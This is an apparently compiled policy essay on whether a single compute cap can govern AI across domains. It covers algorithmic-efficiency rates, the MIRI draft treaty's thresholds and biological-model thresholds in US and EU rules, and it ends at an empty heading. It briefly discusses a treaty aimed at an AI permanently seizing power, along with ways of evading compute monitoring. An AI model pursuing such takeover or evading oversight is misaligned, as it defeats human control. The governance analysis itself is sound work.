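# Algorithmic efficiency in different AI domains and the limits of a single compute cap

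## Compute caps, algorithmic efficiency and the kinds of model involved

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation used to train a single AI model. Over the past few years, researchers and campaigners have proposed such caps as the core of an international treaty, reasoning that the most capable models, and so probably the most dangerous ones, have also taken the most computation to train. Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with less computation, so a cap that prevents a dangerous model from being trained today would allow it in a few years unless governments lowered the cap. The same cap would apply to a chatbot, a program that plays Go and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These may need different amounts of computation, and those amounts may shrink at different rates, so a single cap lowered at one rate may not limit dangerous AI in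 every domain.

### What a compute cap counts

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on its training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. Chip makers also advertise operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

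Sixteen H100s, the next generation of the same chip, cost around $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The same chips would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft prohibits training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The sixteen chips would need two centuries to perform 10^26 FLOP, and finishing in a hundred days would require nearly 12,000 chips. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of that size would cost roughly $70 million, assuming an optimistic price per chip-hour and excluding staff and earlier experiments. The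 largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly rather than compute, but nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. The developer can calculate the training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good financial reasons to get it right. For a treaty, testing the finished model would come too late. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can afterwards run on a cluster of only a few, and that no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

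The other reason is that large training runs physically depend on thousands of specialised chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases its verification scheme on this bottleneck. Inspectors locate the chips, set aside the facilities too small to support a large run, and then check that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. A cloud company or an inspector can also measure how much computing a customer has used without reading the customer's code or data.

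Training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Scaling laws are empirical regularities that relate the compute used to train a model to its loss, meaning its error on test data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but both relationships are loose. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as a filter to identify models for regulators to examine. The EU's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in roughly this way. A developer whose model crosses it has to notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents.

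A cap relies far more on the same crude number, because it forbids whatever lies above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight treaty proposals, finds only four that name a level at which training becomes illegal, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. An earlier review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), includes a proposal as low as 10^21. This million-fold range reflects real uncertainty, since Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale particularly dangerous capabilities would appear. Caps are also hard to verify. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of confirming that a developer has reported its training compute accurately.

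Drafters also have to decide which operations count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large dataset. Their reasons are that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total when they wrote in 2024, and that developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each time would be a burden. They accept that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Scher and colleagues define a training run more broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, explicitly including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. Under that wording, the cap covers game-playing systems as well as language models.

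### Why a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. An algorithm that achieves the same test result with half the operations is twice as efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f represents the current state of the algorithms. As f improves, a given performance needs a smaller budget, so more people can reach it (they call this the access effect), and a given budget produces better performance (the performance effect). A fixed cap limits b but not f, so the best model the law allows improves every year, even though the law has not changed and everyone obeys it.

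Unlike better algorithms, cheaper hardware does not reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, so it does not weaken a cap counted in FLOP. It does increase the number of people who could afford to break the cap. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. That fall reflects both better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

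Two formulas capture the problem. Suppose that the cap starts at C0 and that governments divide it by a factor r every year. After t years it stands at

C(t) = C0 / r^t

Suppose too that some dangerous capability needs D0 operations on the day the treaty takes effect, and that better algorithms divide this requirement by g every year:

D(t) = D0 / g^t

The cap keeps the capability out of lawful reach as long as D(t) is larger than C(t). The safety margin is D(t)/C(t) = (D0/C0) × (r/g)^t, so whether it grows or shrinks depends only on which of r and g is larger. If r equals g, the margin stays constant. If r is smaller than g, it shrinks until the capability requires less compute than the cap allows. If r is larger than g, it grows, and the treaty forbids more and more models that there was no reason to forbid.

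A fixed cap is the case r = 1. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, a capability needs ten times as much, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement falls to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and below the cap a few weeks later. If g differs between language models and protein models, a cap that falls at a single rate r cannot match both. The starting margin also matters, and D0 is the least known term because in most cases nobody has yet produced the capability it refers to.

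If r matches g, the treaty will eventually have to police machines that a small company could own. A cap of 10^24 FLOP that falls threefold a year would be about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years, which sixteen H100s can perform in three days. Barnett describes the end point of this process, where a single consumer chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and governance by compute stops working. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which would lower g so that the cap need not fall as fast. Heim and Koessler, writing about reporting thresholds, add that g is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall, because societies may meanwhile get better at defending themselves. They also note that every reduction brings more start-ups and university groups under the rules.

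### From halving times to yearly factors

Researchers usually report efficiency gains as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. A cap that changes once a year needs a yearly factor. If the halving time is m months, a year contains 12/m halvings, so

g = 2^(12/m)

A halving time of twelve months gives a factor of 2, and one of six months gives a factor of 4. The table applies the formula to four published figures. Two are from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), and one is from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The last column shows how long a requirement of 10^24 FLOP would take to fall to 10^22 at each rate.

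| Halving time | Yearly factor g | Domain of the measurement | Reported by | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown | 8.9 years |
| 9 months | 2.5 | Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Pilz and colleagues | 5.0 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 4.4 years |
| 4 months | 8 | Go, about one year | Hernandez and Brown | 2.2 years |

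Halving times that look similar lead to very different compute requirements within a few years. After five years, a halving time of 16 months cuts the requirement 13-fold, and one of 8 months cuts it 181-fold. The Go figure is the weakest of the four because it compares two systems from a single research group over a short period. Hernandez and Brown warn against treating it as the same sort of trend as the others.

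Sources can also report the same finding in different notations, which makes them look further apart than they are. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, or grows 2.7x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives this as a continuous growth rate of 0.99 per year, which is equivalent because e^0.99 is about 2.7. The estimate's 95% confidence interval, 4.5 to 14.3 months, converts to 1.8x to 6.3x a year, close to the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

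Treating g as a constant is a simplification. Progress comes partly in jumps. By one estimate from Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold. Progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that developers using the most compute have gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers have seen gains much closer to those from better hardware. If that is right, a strict cap would lower g by keeping developers from working at the scale where the largest gains appear, and the cap would not have to fall as fast as historical rates suggest.

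### Four kinds of model under one cap

General-purpose models, such as DeepSeek-V3, learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. Treaty drafters mainly have these models in mind, and the evidence that more compute brings more capability is strongest for them. Game-playing systems are much narrower. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so its developers used compute to produce the training data as well as to train the system on it. Such a system can use a great deal of compute without threatening anyone, and above the cap it would need a carve-out (an exemption for a named use). The draft by Scher and colleagues allows carve-outs and mentions medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

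Biology uses two kinds of model. Protein and genome language models, such as ESM3 for proteins, learn from very large collections of biological sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and a single model can serve many purposes. Specialised biological models do one job; AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein. The main concern with both kinds is that someone might misuse them to help make a biological weapon, whereas the 10^24 FLOP draft came from a fear of uncontrollable superintelligence. Heim and Koessler think that compute thresholds could make sense for biological language models, though they find little research on scaling laws for them. They are more doubtful about specialised models, whose abilities depend much more on data quality and which generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. A hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's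 total is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about three weeks of computing on the sixteen H100s, and a threshold low enough to cover models of that size would also cover many laboratories.

It is harder to guess whether efficiency improves at similar speeds across these kinds of model. Hernandez and Brown attribute most of the gains they measured in image recognition to techniques that are not specific to images, such as better ways of normalising signals inside a network and of scaling its size. This is a reason to expect gains to spread. But they also thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on other tasks, and they left the question open.

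There are three main positions on what to do about this. One is that a single cap, declining at a single rate, should cover every model except those for clearly safe uses, because a rule with few categories gives developers fewer ways to argue that it doesn't apply to them. Another is that biological models should have their own thresholds, since a cap chosen for chatbots may be far above the compute that a worrying biological model needs. The third is that governments should control something other than compute in biology, such as access to the data or the finished models, because small models and good data may be enough to cause harm.

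## The case for one cap and one decline rate for all models

Supporters of a single worldwide cap mainly want to prevent superintelligence, and most of what they propose follows from that aim. An early attempt at treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues published a much fuller draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) is a shorter, informal version of the same plan. The 2025 draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

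Scher and colleagues mention biological weapons as one of several ways people might misuse AI. They think humanity would probably survive such misuse but could not recover if an AI permanently took power from humans. They expect a halt to reduce misuse of powerful models too, but they did not choose their cap to prevent misuse of a small protein model. They therefore care most about the efficiency trend for general-purpose models, which they think could lead to superintelligence.

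### What the draft prohibits

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires permission for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and allows smaller runs without permission. It separately limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues added this limit because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Although governments cannot stop people from running these models, they can prevent substantial changes to them through further training.

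To get permission to start the run, the government responsible must give the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the treaty, supervised access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing at the site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

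The draft's definition of a training run covers gradient-based methods (small steps that reduce the model's error), self-play, and any other kind of search or learning, including large automated searches over training settings if these update the model. Operations in low-precision number formats count in full, so a developer cannot reduce the total by using less precise arithmetic. The definition applies regardless of the model's purpose, so a model trained on genomes faces the same limits as a chatbot. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

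The draft also limits chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. The limit of 16 is a compromise. Hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident, and cheats using 16 H100s would need two years to reach the compute cap. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but Scher and colleagues expect that groups of fewer than 100 chips will already be quite difficult to find. They accept that the limit may have to be lowered to eight.

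### How the cap would come down

Scher and colleagues cite only one yearly rate, a threefold fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which comes from research on language models. They use it to argue for restrictions on research. Their draft includes no schedule for lowering the 10^24 cap and no rate for any particular domain.

Officials would decide each change instead. The technical body can propose new thresholds, which the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, can veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's head, the Director-General, can change a threshold at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and the Council acts only by consensus. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by about 9% in a month, so the emergency power is needed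 mainly for sudden jumps, which Scher and colleagues find especially worrying because they might come with little warning.

The consensus rule makes the cap hard to raise, which Scher and colleagues count as a strength, but it also makes the cap hard to lower. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about a cut, the cap would stay the same while better algorithms allowed more capable models to be trained under it. With a schedule written into the treaty, the cap would fall every year unless both governments agreed to stop it. This seems to be the best reason for supporters of a single cap to want a fixed decline rate as well.

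Nobody knows what the decline rate should be. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3x to 60x a year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the first annual cut would lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 at the low end of that range and to 1.7 × 10^22 at the high end, which is barely above the level at which the draft's monitoring starts.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also leave the figure to judgement. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best. They would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. They don't specify which tests to use, which matters for a cap that covers every domain. If the tests measure language and reasoning, the cap on protein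 models and Go programs will fall at the speed of progress in chatbots.

Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body test models trained within the limits, partly to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. Their starting cap of 10^24 FLOP already needs such a check. In August 2025 it was a third of the compute DeepSeek-V3 had needed, so if efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the cap a year later. They expected something like this, and describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

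As the cap falls, the limit on unmonitored chips has to fall with it. If it fell threefold a year, the limit of sixteen H100s would be less than one after three years. *How to Catch a GPU* explains why this would be hard to enforce. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling equipment that is visible to satellites, but a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. Supporters of the draft therefore rely heavily on the ban on research into better general-purpose algorithms, and would lower the thresholds to account for any progress that happens despite it.

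### Exceptions to the cap

A cap that is low enough for general-purpose models may be too strict for some harmless ones, and the draft handles these case by case. The technical body can authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, though the Executive Council can veto them. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight, and can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues therefore answer the complaint that one number cannot suit every domain by relying on officials' decisions about particular activities, without setting separate caps for different domains.

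Under the whitelist, any run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques that the technical body has approved in advance, and inspectors check the training code against the list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The rule applies in every domain, so a biology group with a new network design would need approval before using it in a run that large.

The draft restricts research less than training. It limits only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Work on particular applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis and materials science, is "permitted and encouraged", but the resulting models are still subject to the limits on training. A drug-discovery model that takes more than 10^22 FLOP to train needs the inspectors' approval, unless a carve-out makes that approval the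 default.

These rules would probably push efficiency trends in different domains further apart. Research that greatly reduced the compute needed to train language models would be illegal, while similar research on protein models would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. If the rules worked, algorithmic efficiency would improve slowly for general-purpose models and at its old speed in biology. Supporters of the draft can accept this, because their cap is meant for general-purpose models. They would be more troubled if techniques spread between the domains, since a laboratory could then legally discover in biology what it was forbidden to look for in language models. There is some reason to expect this, because Hernandez and Brown found that most of the gains in image recognition came from techniques not specific to images.

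### The caps in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* also gives thresholds for two other plans, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025) and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The table lists them with the two proposals already described.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Separate figure for any domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | None; case-by-case carve-outs |
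| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | None listed |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | None listed |

The second row is less certain than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues say regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it, which is weaker than a ban. But Raymond Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the comparison probably has some basis for listing the figure as a strict cap. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to about six years of decline at threefold a year. Still, none of the four proposals sets a separate level for biology, games or any other domain.

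### The arguments for a single number

First, governments can agree more easily on one number. Scher and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often contain numerical limits, which prevent disputes that vaguer wording would cause. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered adding memory speed and the bandwidth between chips to the test for a pause, but decided that these measures were too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. Separate caps for separate domains would also complicate the treaty, because each domain would need a definition, a cap and a decline rate, and the United States and China would have to agree on all of them and on every later change.

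Governments have negotiated several limits at once, which weakens this argument. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the MIRI draft contains three compute thresholds. But inspectors can count warheads and bombers separately because they are physically different objects, whereas a language model and a protein model can train on the same chips.

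Supporters of a single cap therefore rely more on the argument that inspectors can see chips but not what a model is being trained for. A site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can see the power lines that feed it. Scher and colleagues also think that inspectors could distinguish training from the ordinary use of a finished model, because training needs much faster connections between chips. They offer no comparable physical sign of what a model is learning about. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty, Aaron Scher acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish benign AI activities from dangerous ones. Inspectors can enforce a single cap without making that distinction.

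Exemptions still require officials to judge what a run is for. To decide whether a run is really for a self-driving car, they have to look at its code and data, and it is unclear whether they could recognise a disguised general-purpose model. The draft keeps these decisions few by setting a single cap, so that officials judge purpose only when someone asks for an exemption. A treaty with a cap for each domain would require that judgement for every large run.

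Exemptions also give developers a reason to relabel their work. When they define AI, Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty covering only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI so that they could keep racing toward superintelligence. The same incentive would exist between domains. If scientific models could use 10^26 FLOP and chatbots only 10^24, a company could train a general-purpose model on a mixture of scientific papers and other text and call it a scientific model. Under the draft, a company cannot just claim that its model belongs to a category, because it has to persuade the technical body that its own activity is safe.

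Suspicion of cheating can do harm even if nobody cheats. Barnett, who would also permit training in "narrow, safe domains", notes that monitors must then be able to verify that only approved work is running. If governments come to believe that rivals can fool the monitors, they may demand to see everything that runs on every chip or, as a last resort, insist that rivals switch their chips off. A loosely defined exemption for biology could therefore make the treaty more intrusive for every other user of AI chips.

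The last argument is that a cap that is too loose does more harm than one that is too strict. Too strict a cap on a harmless domain makes researchers lose time applying for a carve-out, while too loose a cap on a dangerous one may let somebody legally train a model whose deletion no government could verify. Supporters of the single cap therefore consider it prudent to set the decline rate r at least as high as the fastest rate of improvement g in any domain that could lead to superintelligence, and to use carve-outs for domains that don't need so strict a limit. This reasoning is sound, but how much carve-outs help depends on how quickly officials decide on them. The draft sets no deadline for these decisions, and each cut in the thresholds would bring more applications.

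### The objection from biosecurity

The draft treaty encourages research, including drug discovery, which uses some of the same biological AI models that worry biosecurity experts. Many of these models are small, and a developer can train any model below 10^22 FLOP without telling the technical body. A critic can therefore argue that the treaty would heavily restrict chatbots while leaving the tools closest to biological weapons alone, and even promoting research on them.

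Part of the reply is that the treaty has a different purpose and does not have to do everything. Scher and colleagues expect that separate agreements would probably cover the different parts of their plan, as with nuclear weapons. They also say governments could immediately work with China on standards for openly released models and on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A government could sign the compute treaty and regulate biological models under other laws.

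The reply's stronger point is that the draft already gives inspectors some control over larger biological models. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, a specialised counterpart of DeepSeek-V3 would still need more than the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts, so inspectors would see its code and data before training began. Scher and colleagues also want the technical body to test whether models are becoming dangerously capable in particular domains, and to examine training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model for a dangerous task. If a test gave cause for concern, the body could pause a whole class of training runs, and so stop a dangerous line of work in biology without a separate biological cap.

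This control has gaps. A carve-out for medical technology could create a presumption of approval in the range where inspectors would otherwise review drug-discovery models. The whitelist would not help much, because it concerns techniques, and a harmful biological model could use ordinary ones. None of the technical body's seven initial divisions specialises in biology, although the Director-General could create one that did. Models below 10^22 FLOP would not be reviewed at all. Scher and colleagues exempt them because AIs trained at about that scale have so far appeared innocuous, but they made that judgement with the algorithms of 2025 and superintelligence in mind.

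## The case for separate compute thresholds for biological models

Biosecurity researchers who want a separate limit for biological models point out that these models take relatively little compute to train. The largest one that Epoch AI identified in a 2024 survey, a protein language model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It would be legal under the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and it used less than a thousandth of the compute at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training. A single cap low enough to cover it, say 10^23 FLOP, would also ban language models trained with as much compute as GPT-3, a 2020 model that hardly anyone now considers dangerous. A second, lower limit for biology would let governments restrict such a model without tightening the limit on language models.

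A small model needs a stricter limit only if it is unusually dangerous for its size. Two sources argue that biological models may be, but neither argument is based on measurements. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Melissa Hopkins, 2025) argues that chatbots might help more people attempt a biological attack, whereas biological models could one day make any attack far more devastating. The advocacy group Encode told the US Commerce Department that models trained narrowly on biological data, with much less compute than the department's thresholds, could pose as much risk as a general-purpose model above them.

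The argument for intervening before training is also stronger in biology, because developers of biological models usually publish the weights (the trained parameters), while the companies behind leading chatbots often keep theirs private.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. But they also recommended focusing on models built for biology instead of on all general-purpose models, so someone can agree that the risk is not immediate and still think that biological models need their own rules.

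### Executive Order 14110

The United States is the only government known to have set a lower compute threshold for biology. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broad models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The tests covered, among other things, whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons.

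The Secretary was to write a technical definition of the models covered. Until then, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained primarily on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. They could still train models of any size.

Section 4.2 gives no reason for either number. The same order commissioned a study from the National Academies on how models trained on biological data might increase biosecurity risks, so the White House chose its biological threshold before it had that evidence. Officials probably set each threshold near the compute of the largest models in its field. The Commerce Department later wrote that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and 10^23 was close to the top of the range for biology. The thousandfold gap between the thresholds is also wider than the hundredfold difference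 in compute that Heim and Koessler give between general-purpose and specialised models.

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared the lower threshold with data on nearly a hundred models. xTrimoPGLM-100B, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research trained on 768 A100 chips from January to June 2023, exceeded it about sixfold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold, or about a year's growth in training compute at the time. The order's threshold therefore left out most researchers but would soon apply to the leading laboratories.

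The US reporting rule was much less able to cover xTrimoPGLM-100B itself, because such a rule has little force over a model trained in China. An international agreement would work better, and it could cover most of the field with few signatories. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other universities looked at the twenty biological models with the most training compute in Epoch's data and found that all but two had an author in the United States.

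The word "primarily" left another gap, because a developer could train a large language model on every known protein sequence without making it primarily biological. Epoch AI estimated that all known protein sequences, about 7 billion of them, come to roughly 1.4 trillion tokens, the units of data used in training. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about 10 trillion tokens, so the proteins would make up only about a seventh of its data. Its developer would have nothing to report below 10^26 FLOP. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, took more than 10^23 FLOP and was trained partly on protein and gene databases, but Epoch thought it probably fell outside the lower threshold because its data was not primarily biological.

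A treaty with a general cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave less room for this. By the usual rule for language models, in which training data grow with the square root of compute, a model at that cap would train on about 3 trillion tokens. Known proteins would make up nearly half of those tokens.

The biological threshold did not last long. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reporting duty into regulation (Federal Register, 2024). The operative text included only the 10^26 threshold, and the department said it would cover biological models in a separate survey. The rule's definition of a dual-use foundation model also required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, which would exclude many biological models whatever their compute. On 20 January 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked the order that set the biological threshold, according to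 Aona AI's *US Executive Order 14110*, a reference page for compliance teams.

### The Johns Hopkins proposal

In August 2024, while the order was still in force, *AI and biosecurity*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, proposed different criteria. A federal agency would evaluate two classes of biological model before release. The first is models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of biological data. The second is models trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible, such as new data linking viral genes to a virus's capacity for pandemic spread.

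The first class was empty or nearly empty when the proposal was written, since 10^26 is about 170 times the training compute of xTrimoPGLM-100B. Most of the proposal's effect comes from the second class, for which it gives no compute figure. In practice, the proposal relies on officials knowing what data a developer used, with the amount of compute as a secondary test.

They set the threshold this high because they expected the models of 2024 to pose no substantial risk and thought that trying to control a wide range of research "would likely do more harm than good". The agency would test whether a model could contribute substantially to a pandemic and would restrict access only if the results justified it, with a presumption in favour of openness. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have put many harmless protein models through that process.

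Counting operations also cannot distinguish a model trained on public protein sequences from one of the same size trained on scarce experimental results, and Bloomfield and colleagues think the second is more likely to be dangerous. Fine-tuning makes this distinction more important because adapting a published model to new data often takes much less compute than training a large one from scratch. A developer could therefore add sensitive data to an existing model without coming near any threshold set for the original training run.

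### The European criterion

The European Union also uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but with almost the opposite effect. Under the AI Act, the Commission can treat a model as posing "systemic risk" only if it is general-purpose. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chatbot above that threshold meets both conditions, but the largest version of ESM3 meets only the first, because it reads and generates proteins.

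The Commission justifies the second condition by arguing that models which generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include ones trained to play chess or model the weather. The condition is a reasonable test of whether a model can do many things, but a model must meet it before the strictest rules can apply, and it is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous in biology. The Act's drafters did think about biology, since the annex that guides the Commission in designating risky models below the automatic threshold of 10^25 FLOP mentions biological sequences.

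Hopkins thinks the Commission could close the gap without changing the law, either by declaring that a protein sequence counts as language or by using a clause in the guidelines that admits other models if they show exceptional generality. The first option is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own reasoning, which depends on what people do with human language. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) agree that the guidelines leave ESM3 out and offer four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 individually or rewrite the guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, or they could use other laws, such as export controls. Qureshi and colleagues consider individual designation the easiest in the short term, but Hopkins fears that judging models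 one at a time would produce uneven results and miss those that nobody refers to the Commission.

Neither proposes a separate biological threshold, and ESM3 suggests why one at 10^23 FLOP might disappoint. Hopkins gives about 10^24 FLOP for its largest version. Qureshi and colleagues give almost the same figure, 1.07 × 10^24, for the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which they say was trained on 771 billion tokens. Hopkins's attribution is more plausible, because training a model of this type takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If both versions were trained on the same amount of data, the smallest would have taken about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP and the largest, with 98 billion parameters, about 4.5 × 10^23.

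On that estimate, a threshold of 10^23 would cover the largest version, which is available only through the company's filtered service, but miss the small one, which anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues believe that all the versions have the same core functions, though the larger ones do better on harder tasks. Supporters of a separate threshold would have to show that the danger comes from this extra performance, or set the threshold below 10^22.

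### Laws and bills since the order

No federal law has replaced the American threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November 2026, reports that Congress has given no agency broad authority over AI. The bills it describes concern standards for biological data, evaluation tools and assessments of biological threats, and it mentions no compute threshold in any of them. The only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), which covers selected topics, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images published without consent. New White House policies of July and November 2026 cover laboratory research and orders of synthetic DNA, and impose few requirements on developers of biological models.

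A bill introduced in 2025 contains only a general compute threshold. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could change the definition only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution. Based on their compute figures, xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 would both fall far below the threshold.

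| Rule or proposal | General threshold | Threshold for biological models | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | 10^23, if trained primarily on biological sequences | Reports to the government |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule (2024) | 10^26 | None; left to a separate survey | Quarterly notices, then questions |
| Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) | None | 10^26 as an example; lower, with no figure, for sensitive data | Evaluation before release |
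| EU guidelines (2025) | 10^23 and language, image or video output | None | Documentation; stricter duties from 10^25 |
| Bill in Congress (2025) | 10^26 | None | Participation in federal evaluation |

All five attach duties to a threshold without banning training above it. A treaty that capped training at 10^23 FLOP would have outlawed xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM3, along with any use they have in designing medicines. The figure would be easier to defend as a licensing threshold. Licensing at that level would add little to the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which monitoring of every kind of model already starts at 10^22 FLOP, but much more to the plans of Miotti and Aguirre, whose licences start at 10^25.

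### What a separate decline rate would need

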